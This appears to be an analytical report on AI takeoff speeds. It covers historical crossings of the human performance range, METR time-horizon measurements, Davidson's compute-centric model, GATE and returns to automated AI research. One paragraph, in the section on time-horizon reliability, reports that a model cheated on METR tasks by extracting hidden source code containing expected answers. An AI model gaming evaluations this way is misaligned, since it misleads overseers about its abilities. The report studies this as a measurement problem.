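| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays like a beginner | 2006: Rybka's rating passes the best human's | 49 |
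| Draughts | About 1956, and no later than 1961: Samuel's program beats beginners | 1994: Chinook wins the world title | 33 to 38 |
| Go | By 1987: programs beat beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998: programs can beat new players | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | About 20 |
| Limit poker | 1997: Loki plays better than average | 2015: Cepheus is unbeatable | 18 |
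| Spotting diabetic eye disease | 1996: a program is just below expert level | 2016: Google's program matches eight specialists | 20 |
| Sorting ImageNet photographs | 2012: AlexNet beats untrained people | 2015: a Microsoft program beats a trained person | 3 |

The length of a crossing depends heavily on where it starts and ends. An average chess player has a rating of about 1500, and *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the best program of 1984 had 1631. Chess programs therefore took about 27 years to get from beginner to slightly above average and another 22 to pass the best human. The poker program Polaris, developed in 2007, beat a team of six professionals well before Cepheus became unbeatable. Ending the poker crossing with Polaris would shorten it to roughly ten years.

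Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye from high blood sugar. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* says that programs took about ten years to reach expert level, but the dates it gives are twenty years apart. The 1996 program already found 88 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent for the average specialist, but it cleared only 84 percent of healthy eyes, while specialists cleared 95 percent. Google's program found 97.5 percent of cases and cleared 93.4 percent of healthy eyes. The twenty years between the two programs therefore cover only the top of the human range.

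ImageNet is the only crossing in the table that took less than a decade, and its range may be unusually narrow. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based the untrained level on five people who labelled photographs, with a median score of 81 percent. It based the trained level on one person who had learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred images, and whose error rate was 5.1 percent. Hardly anyone sorts ImageNet photographs for a living or in competitions, so nobody knows how well the best human could do. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* instead defines the range as twice the trained person's error rate to half of it, and finds that machines crossed it in four years.

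Progress in computer chess did not slow much around the level of the best humans, and programs kept improving long after no human could compete with them. The best program's rating rose by about 58 points a year between 1984 and 2006, and by about 47 points a year from then until 2020, when it reached 3558.

### Mathematics and software in the 2020s

AI has moved through much of the human range in mathematics faster than it did in any of the games. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes a 2023 model that could not reliably add four-digit numbers and a 2024 model that could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. In 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In 2026, it began to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although some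 of the first ones may have gone unsolved because nobody had tried them. Later that year, AI agents at OpenAI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

AI therefore took about two years to get from struggling with school competitions to proving results that the best mathematicians could not. These dates are less precise than the chess ratings because they come from a handful of memorable successes and failures. The models that could not add reliably in 2023 were already doing well on difficult exams, so they were below human level in only some respects.

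Mathematics also involves more than proof. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of inquiry. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. AI has passed the best humans at proof on at least some famous problems, but it may have barely started to cross the human range in choosing what to prove.

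For software, the most useful record comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. A 50 percent horizon of two hours means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The AI itself may finish them in minutes.

To measure it, METR collects tasks in programming, AI research and related work. It times people on some of them and estimates how long the rest would take. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks, which each model typically attempts eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

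chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long a human takes and *h* is the AI's 50 percent horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the AI's chance of success is one half. *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and the 80 percent horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). An AI with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours has an 80 percent horizon of two hours if *β* is 1, and half an hour if *β* is 0.5.

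The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 in this table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

| Model | Date | 50 percent horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
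| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four and a half months. METR updated the series in November 2026 with new results on AI research and development (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

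That is about tenfold growth a year. The essay *METR Time Horizons* found nearly the same pace for models released in 2024 and 2025 but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds, and could not keep expanding it as fast once it used a large share of their computing power. The figures for late 2026 show no slowdown yet.

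### Where the time horizon stops being reliable

Measuring a long horizon requires long tasks, and METR's earlier set had none over 30 hours. The set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. With errors this large, the tasks that appear longest tend to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are.

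At this end of the scale, small choices in the analysis also have large effects. METR's central estimate of the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowers the estimate to 9 hours, even though it improves the model's record. This is because occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve extends further into long tasks. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduces the model's estimated horizon to a little over 7 hours.

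Cheating can affect measured time horizons even more. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* suggests that METR may eventually be able to tell whether an AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether the AI's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

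Even an accurate time horizon would not show when AI passes the best human programmers, because it measures the length of tasks and does not show where the top of the human range is. Real work is also messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80 percent horizons that models' ECI scores would predict with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The conversion from ECI scores, or workplace tasks that were impossible to begin with, could explain part of that gap. But a gap this large makes it unsafe to treat a one-week horizon as the ability to do a programmer's job for a week.

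### What the cases imply for general AI

All of these crossings took years, which counts against the idea that AI passes from ordinary to outstanding in a day. But it would also be a mistake to apply an average of "about twenty years" to future AI, partly because of how researchers chose the cases.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* began with a question about skills at which machines have already surpassed humans. Lists of such skills tend to leave out the longest transitions, because they exclude skills for which AI is still slowly passing through the human range. Dexterity is one example, since robots remain below human level at most physical tasks.

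The prominence of old board games has the opposite effect. Chess programs could play like beginners almost as soon as they could play at all, so they were already in the human range during the decades when the field was weakest. Image classifiers stayed below the level of untrained people for at least 14 years, then crossed the human range in three years. AI might also pass quickly through the human range on other skills that were out of reach until computers became powerful.

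Chess programmers also had far fewer resources than AI companies do now. Christopher Strachey wrote the first draughts program in his spare time. The computing power available to chess programmers grew much more slowly than AI companies' does today. If their hardware doubled every two years, it improved by about 7.4 orders of magnitude in 49 years. Training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, and at that rate it would make the same gain in about ten and a half years.

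Algorithms improved as well. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of the program Stockfish and attributes 30 to 50 percent of recent rating gains to computing power and the rest to better algorithms. If that split held for the whole 49 years, the human range in chess would span about 15 to 25 orders of magnitude of effective compute. At the late-2026 rate of 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, crossing it would take 9 to 15 years.

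This would be much wider than any of the estimates in the previous section, but there are good reasons to distrust it. It applies a split from recent programs to very different ones from the 1950s, and it counts the computing power that chess programs use while playing as if it were training compute. The time taken also depends on the method. AlphaGo Zero passed through the top of the human range in about a day of training, while Go programs as a whole took over 30 years to cross the full range, most of which went into finding a method that could do it.

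So history gives little support for any particular number of years. The two quickest cases, image classification and mathematical proof, come from the period of large neural networks. They are probably a better guide than chess to how fast AI can cross the human range at one skill when companies put a lot of effort into it, but they don't show how long AI would take to do so at every skill.

### Why an uneven profile matters

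A program could play beginner's chess in 1957, and in 2006 Rybka could beat any human player, but neither date marks when AI as a whole reached or passed human level. AI left the human range in chess before it entered that range in image classification. Because abilities develop at different times, the period near human level can last much longer than AI takes to cross the human range in any one skill.

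Current systems perform very unevenly across tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 98 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer work, and took about 40 minutes per task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

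The differences can be large within a single profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). They completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

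Standard benchmarks may understate this unevenness. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 170 on an ECI scale for mathematics and 164 on one for software engineering. If the two scales are comparable, the difference equals only about five months of progress at 14 points a year. But both scales are built from benchmarks, which favour tasks with clear answers. The gap between solving FrontierMath problems and doing an employee's job is probably much larger.

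An invented example shows how much this affects the length of the human-level period. Suppose the human range spans 30 ECI points for each of three skills: proving theorems, doing ordinary office work and deciding which research is worth doing. AI enters the range for the first two in January 2024 and for the third in January 2027. It improves at theorem proving by 14 points a year, the recent pace of the best ECI scores. It improves at the other two by 6 points a year, the pace of models without the reasoning step. AI then passes the best humans at theorem proving in early 2026, at office work in January 2029 and at choosing research in January 2032.

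| What has to be in the human range | AI near human level | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the three skills | September 2024 to February 2028 | 3.5 years |
| The middle skill, office work | January 2024 to January 2029 | 5 years |
| Most skills at first, then the weakest until it passes the best humans | January 2024 to January 2032 | 8 years |

When the average passes the top of the range in 2028, AI is still worse than the best humans at two of the three skills, but it is good enough at theorem proving to make up for them. The average is also a poor guide to when the weakest skill will catch up. If AI's ability to choose research improved by 3 points a year instead of 6, the average would pass the top only about two months later, but the weakest skill would not catch up until 2037. By the strictest count, AI would then have been near human level for 13 years.

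The strictest count is the right one for TED-AI, which has to beat the experts at virtually everything. By that count, the human-level period has probably already begun, because AI can pass for a capable professional at a wide range of work but its weakest important skills still fall well short of the best humans. The period could therefore last a long time even if AI keeps improving quickly at mathematics and programming.

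AI's effects on the world depend more on whether people can cover for the weakness. A mathematician can choose a problem in an afternoon and leave AI to work on the proof, so AI's inability to choose good problems may cause little delay. Covering for it would be harder in a five-year drug development program run by AI. The program would need good decisions about which results to trust and which lines of research to abandon, and if people had to make all of them, they could limit how fast it moves.

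Today's weaknesses may not last. Mathematics competitions looked like a weakness in 2024, and within two years mathematics was one of AI's greatest strengths. But mathematical answers are unusually easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can often verify an answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that such training is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. It also reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

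Machines can take a long time to pass through the human range even on tasks where their answers are easy to check. Researchers could compare eye-disease programs with specialists' diagnoses from the start, but the programs stayed just below expert level for twenty years, until Google trained a large neural network on the problem. A weakness in AI judgment could last as long if fixing it requires a method that nobody has found, or disappear within a year or two if more of the current kind of training is enough.

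## A model of takeoff driven by computing power

Dividing the width of the human range by the pace of progress gives a useful answer only if the pace is known. Tom Davidson's 2023 model is meant to predict that pace, including how much it rises once AI does part of the work of improving AI. The model builds on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing power it would take to train human-level AI and when developers would have that much.

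Davidson's summary for the funder Open Philanthropy describes a loop:

1. An AI's ability depends on the effective compute used to train it.
2. More able AI can do more of the economy's cognitive tasks. In Davidson's best-guess settings, AI can do 20 percent of them after a training run of 10³² operations (single additions or multiplications) with the algorithms of 2020, and all of them after 10³⁶.
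3. AI takes over some of the work of designing algorithms and chips, so both improve faster. It also makes the economy larger and attracts investors, so developers spend more on training.
4. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets raise the effective compute of the next large training run, and the loop starts again.

The three inputs multiply:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the training run

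Davidson measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by pay, to AI that could automate all of them. A task counts as automated only if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. An AI that writes excellent business emails has not automated email if there are only enough chips to run one copy. Davidson chose 20 percent because AI might reach 5 percent through a single success such as self-driving cars, and at 50 percent it might already be transforming the world. AI at the 20 percent mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

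Partial automation speeds up research in two ways. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a laboratory. The staff move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people and the laboratory's output doubles. AI can also do its own half in far larger quantities than people did, which helps further until the human half holds everything up. If AI automates a share *x* of the tasks, the immediate speed-up lies between these limits:

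1 ÷ (1 − *x*) and 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)³

Automating 20 percent of the tasks makes research 1.25 to 2 times as fast, automating half makes it 2 to 8 times as fast, and automating three quarters makes it 4 to 64 times as fast. The upper figure in each range is roughly the cube of the lower, and the exponent of 3 is Davidson's guess at how much unautomated tasks slow the rest. The speed-up fades over time because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner.

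### From a gap to a number of years

As with the human range, the length of takeoff is roughly the gap in effective compute divided by the speed of crossing it. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, break the speed down in orders of magnitude a year:

| Source of growth | Decade before 2023 | During the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 (3.2-fold) | 0.3 (2-fold) |
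| Cheaper chips | 0.1 (1.3-fold) | 0.2 (1.6-fold) |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 (2.5-fold) | 0.8 (6.3-fold) |
| Total | 1.0 (10-fold) | 1.3 (20-fold) |

Spending grows more slowly during the crossing because developers' budgets and the world's supply of chips are limited. Chips and algorithms improve twice as fast because AI does some of the research. The total growth is 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude takes about 2.7 years. If spending slowed but AI didn't help with research, the total would be 0.8 a year and takeoff would last about 4.4 years.

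The full model replaces these fixed speeds with equations that relate research spending to progress. Davidson fitted them to historical data, in which each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research produced roughly five doublings of operations per dollar. For software, each doubling of spending produced roughly 1.25 doublings of efficiency, although Davidson calls the spending estimate behind that figure shaky.

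Davidson reaches the central result in stages, starting with a gap of four orders of magnitude:

| Version | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation, with human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model, with human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI automating research and other work | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

Help from AI therefore shortens takeoff from twelve years to five. The median across the simulations is shorter still, partly because many of them have a narrower gap. If human-level AI is fairly easy to train, the gap between today's AI and full automation can't be wide. In some simulations, AI research is also easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI is already speeding up its own development when takeoff begins.

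### How wide the gap is

Davidson's best guess is a gap of about four orders of magnitude, but anything from one to eight seemed plausible. The evidence is indirect:

| Evidence | Suggested gap |
|---|---|
| Full automation needs about 10³⁶ operations, and 300 times the training of early-2023 models would probably not reach the 20 percent mark | Less than 9 |
| GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size | About 5 |
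| Language models seem likely to master some benchmarks with 10,000 times less compute than others | 4 or more |
| Larger brains go with higher intelligence, both among people and across species | About 2 |
| AI might learn the easiest tasks from practice lasting seconds but need practice lasting a month for the hardest | More than 5 |
| Automating part of a job is difficult in practice | Narrower |

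The last row depends on what "readily" means. Suppose an AI can do a fifth of a lawyer's tasks, but those tasks are closely connected to the rest, and the firm has organized its work around one person who knows the whole case. If reorganizing would take several years, the AI cannot readily automate that fifth. By the time an AI fits easily into the firm, it may be close to doing the whole job.

However, machines have often automated a lot of work without coming close to automating all of it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson suggests that people may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks done in 1700, when most people farmed. Tractors and other farm machines did not quickly lead to machines that could do everything else. AI might similarly automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks by being very good at those that reward memory, speed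 and tireless attention.

### What gives one year and what gives ten

The simulations give a wide range of takeoff lengths. The table also shows a rerun in which human-level AI is easier to train, with a median requirement of about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶. It also includes Davidson's own estimates, which adjust for factors the model leaves out.

| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Simulations | Easier to train | Davidson's own view |
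|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 20 percent | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 50 percent | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 3 years |
| 80 percent | 7.6 years | 3.9 years | 10 years |
| 90 percent | 12.5 years | 6.1 years | 20 years |

Davidson estimates that even if AI ability rises without sudden jumps, takeoff has about a 15 percent chance of lasting less than a year and a 60 percent chance of lasting less than five. Allowing for jumps raises the chance that it lasts less than a year to about 25 percent. Davidson puts the chance that it lasts more than ten years at about 20 percent, which leaves about 55 percent for one to ten years.

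These figures cover tasks across the whole economy. For tasks in AI research alone, the median in the simulations is 4.3 years, and the probability Davidson gives to more than ten years rises to about 30 percent. AI probably reaches the 20 percent mark in AI research first, so that period starts earlier. Both periods end when AI matches human professionals, so neither includes the time from then to superintelligence.

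Davidson thinks effective compute will probably grow more than fivefold a year while AI crosses the gap, and could grow a hundredfold a year. A gap of two orders of magnitude would take one year to cross at the hundredfold rate, while a gap of seven orders of magnitude would take ten years at the fivefold rate.

A one-year takeoff usually needs a narrow gap and plenty of room to expand the largest training run. If that run uses only a small share of the world's AI chips, a developer can make it much larger by using more of them, without waiting for new factories. A one-year takeoff is also more likely if AI has already automated much of AI research by the time it reaches the 20 percent mark.

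Davidson found it difficult to get a takeoff of more than ten years from the model unless full automation was so hard that human-level AI would have taken at least 10³⁸ operations to train with 2020 algorithms. Progress could also slow if the largest training run already used most of the available chips, chip designs approached physical limits, or new researchers took years to become useful.

A slow takeoff does not necessarily delay human-level AI. If human-level AI remains equally hard to build, a wider gap between useful AI and human-level AI means that useful AI appears earlier and has longer to speed up research. In Davidson's model, shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years.

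### Objections to the model

The model ranks every AI on a single scale, but AI can be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. A reviewer of Davidson's work argues in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that this undermines much of the evidence about the gap between the valuable tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest. The amount of compute a program needs to go from beginner to champion at Go is weak evidence about that gap, especially since only the very best players can earn a living from the game.

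The reviewer also objects to blending different kinds of evidence into one estimate. Brain comparisons and benchmark comparisons each give only a minimum size for the gap, so the largest minimum should count most. If tasks that AI learns by trial and error are another four orders of magnitude harder than language tasks, the gap could exceed eight orders of magnitude. At 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, closing a gap of eight would take about six years.

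Davidson's model can represent uneven abilities with a wider gap, but this reflects only how long AI takes to cross the gap, not which tasks it masters first. Takeoff would be faster than the model predicts if AI mastered AI research early, and slower if it did so late.

The same reviewer thinks the model may underestimate progress in algorithms. Davidson multiplies software efficiency by computing power, so in his model a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. But when developers replaced the LSTM, an older language network, with the transformer, the advantage grew with the size of the training run. If that trend held from 10²⁴ operations to 10³⁶, the change would be worth about 150 times as much as Davidson's multiplication implies. The reviewer would not be shocked if a new trick soon took AI to full automation. Reasoning models, which appeared later, were a trick of roughly this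 kind. They more than doubled the yearly gain in ECI scores but did not take AI straight to full automation.

Another objection is that Davidson has to assume how much training human-level AI needs. The figure of 10³⁶ comes mostly from Cotra's comparisons with biology, and Davidson found that it affects the length of takeoff more than any other input. The reviewer distrusts such comparisons and suspects that artificial networks could match the brain with 1 percent as many connections.

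The assumed training requirement affects the chance of a long takeoff much more than the median length. In the rerun with easier training, cutting the median requirement by a factor of 100,000 shortens the median takeoff by only about a year, from 2.9 years to 1.7. But it makes a ten-year takeoff much less likely. One takeoff in ten lasts longer than 12.5 years in the original simulations, compared with one in ten lasting longer than 6.1 years in the rerun.

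The model also leaves out data and assumes that organizations start using AI as soon as it is ready. Collecting examples of skilled work or building realistic practice environments could take years, even with plenty of chips. Davidson adds about 30 percent to the length of takeoff for these and similar delays, but expects them to be short inside AI companies, where regulators and wary customers don't slow adoption. In the wider economy, Davidson expects AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of tasks to more than 95 percent in about three years, but expects the same increase in actual use to take about ten years if AI remains under human control.

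Davidson partly accounts for delays by counting AI only if it is usable within a year, which narrows the gap. The reviewer replies that a narrower gap does not have the same effect as a delay, because runaway growth requires each improvement to feed into the next almost immediately. If a laboratory always needs three months to put a new model to work, progress cannot keep accelerating without limit, however narrow the gap is.

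### How the inputs compare with 2023 to 2026

The reviewer suggested testing the model by starting it in 2012 and checking its predictions for the following ten years. The years since 2023 provide a rougher test, at least of the model's inputs.

Software has improved much faster than Davidson assumed. The model starts with software efficiency doubling every two and a half years, or growing about 1.3-fold a year, a rate Davidson described as conservative. Epoch AI's best guess is now about tenfold a year, and even the lower estimates are around three- or fourfold. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, these estimates are roughly four to eight times Davidson's rate. Training compute has been less surprising, growing about fourfold a year in the decade before 2023 and about fivefold a year now.

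The largest training run when Davidson wrote used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If effective compute had grown since the start of 2023 at the late-2026 rate of 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, it would now be about 10³¹. It would reach Davidson's 20 percent mark in mid-2027 and the level for full automation in late 2029. At one order of magnitude a year, full automation would come in 2034. Davidson's best-guess scenario puts full automation in 2044, even though it includes help from AI, which these two calculations leave out.

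The pace of 1.7 is already faster than the 1.3 that Davidson's slides give for the crossing. If AI then doubled the speed of software progress again, as Davidson assumes, the total pace would be about 2.7, and AI would cross a gap of 3.5 in 16 months.

That estimate may be too short, because the gap and the speed must be measured in the same units. Davidson estimated the gap partly from how much better each GPT model was than the last. If algorithms were improving faster than anyone realized, those models gained more effective compute than Davidson thought, and each tenfold increase improved ability by less. The gap would then also be wider, so a higher measured speed would not necessarily shorten takeoff by the same proportion.

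Nobody knows whether takeoff has started, either. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that there is no straightforward way to measure the share of tasks that AI could automate. In early 2023, Davidson put that share below 1 percent because AI revenue was less than $100 billion a year. But revenue understates what AI could do if most organizations have yet to adopt it.

### GATE and the choice to invest

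Davidson's weakest assumptions may be about investment. In the model, investment surges once AI could readily automate about 6 percent of tasks, then grows at rates that Davidson based on past booms and wartime production. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) instead calculates investment from its expected benefits. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

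GATE keeps Davidson's gap, and once AI passes the lower threshold, automation rises in proportion to the orders of magnitude of effective compute gained. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of the tasks that remained at the threshold. GATE also lets AI make up for less training by using more computing power per task. In one example from the paper, a hundredfold increase in computing power per task has the same effect as ten times as much training.

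Expanding the stock of chips rapidly is very expensive in GATE, because chip factories take about two years to build and rely on specialized suppliers. With the default settings, chips cost about a third more than their basic price when the stock grows by 10 percent a year, and ten times the basic price when it grows by 100 percent. Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought it represented how revenue from automation pays for more chip factories better than Davidson's model did.

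The models also treat AI research differently. The AI Futures Project groups them together as models of automated AI research, but in GATE's equations research depends only on how much money goes into it. AI systems speed up research only indirectly, by making the economy richer, which leads to more research spending. By default, doubling spending on software research makes software improve only about 10 percent faster. Software efficiency also has a ceiling, at 10,000 to 100,000 times its 2025 level, and progress slows as software approaches it. Halfway to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude, software improves at half the speed it otherwise would.

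In GATE's simulations, according to Epoch AI, the economic gains arrive over roughly a decade as AI takes over more tasks, with very fast growth long before the end. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* cites a default forecast of 23 percent world growth in 2027, which its hosts found hard to take seriously. Epoch AI later added cautious investors, underfunded research and workers who cannot change jobs to the model. It reports that world growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

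Epoch AI concedes that some of GATE's predictions are unrealistic. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20 percent of world output to AI, or about $22 trillion a year, whereas the major AI companies spent about $200 billion in 2024. Real investors do not know in advance that full automation is coming, and they cannot capture all its benefits.

GATE's decade is not directly comparable with Davidson's three years because it describes economic gains, not just what AI could do. GATE also leaves out the most powerful part of Davidson's loop, in which AI does the work of researchers. If chips and experiments limit what these AI researchers can achieve, Davidson's model can also much more easily produce a takeoff of close to a decade.

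## Whether AI research done by AI would speed up or stall

Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company can run far more researchers than it could hire. Leading companies now employ thousands. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that the chips one leading developer has today could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as current systems.

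If these AI researchers make software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, and the larger workforce looks for the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, and slows down if it doesn't.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that the AI workforce would probably grow fast enough for research to speed up rather than stall. They argued that the first AI able to fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced AI within months, even on the same chips.

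Full automation needs a definition because people could still speed up research that AI can do alone. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) counts AI research as fully automated if dismissing all the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25 percent, a threshold she calls arbitrary. AI would pass a much earlier milestone when it could make any progress without people, however slowly.

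### How returns to research set the pace

*Returns to research*, or *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, total research must quadruple to make software twice as efficient.

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed and nothing else limits progress. After each doubling of software efficiency, the same chips do twice as much research per month, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

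time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. The table shows how long ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, would take if the first took four months. The durations are this report's own calculations from the formula, not a published forecast.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings |
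|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 25 months |
| 1 | The same | 40 months |
| 0.77 | 1.23 times as long | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 18 years |

A doubling time of four months is close to the current pace, since software that improves tenfold a year doubles in efficiency about every 3.6 months. A thousandfold gain is three orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is one plausible width for the human range.

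Takeoff lasts one year if *r* is about 2.3 and ten years if *r* is about 0.77. If the human range spans six orders of magnitude instead of three, those values become about 2.4 and 0.95, so an *r* even slightly below 1 makes takeoff last more than a decade.

The band also depends on how long the first doubling takes. The sudden arrival of millions of AI researchers might cut that time from four months to one, which would make every duration in the table a quarter as long. A takeoff of one to ten years would then require an *r* between about 0.63 and 0.95, and at an *r* of 2 the thousandfold gain would take just over three months.

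The formula assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, but they might duplicate each other's efforts. If a doubled workforce made only 1.4 times as much progress, ten doublings would take about 21 months at an *r* of 2 and seven years at an *r* of 0.7. Duplication therefore makes both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that software efficiency has recently doubled about 1.33 times a year and research staff about 1.24 times. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 1.07.

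Tadepalli compares this result with earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill. The last column gives the result of the formula above for each central value, again assuming the first doubling takes four months.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central *r* | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 7 years |
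| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 33 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 25 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 23 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 14 months |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of computing | None given | 1 to 4 | 10 to 40 months |

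Every central estimate gives a takeoff of between one and ten years, but the ranges are too wide to rule out faster or slower ones. Ten doublings take less than a year at the top of Tadepalli's range and about 1,200 years at the bottom, where progress would in practice depend entirely on new chips.

The largest source of error is the pace of software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes *r* exactly 1. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold software progress a year would make *r* 2.1, and its 80 percent range, from twofold to fiftyfold, would put *r* between 0.6 and 3.6.

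Research effort is hard to measure too. Staff numbers include people who do no research and leave out the AI that now does some of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of research computing power going to internal coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, recent software progress took more effort than it seems, and *r* is lower.

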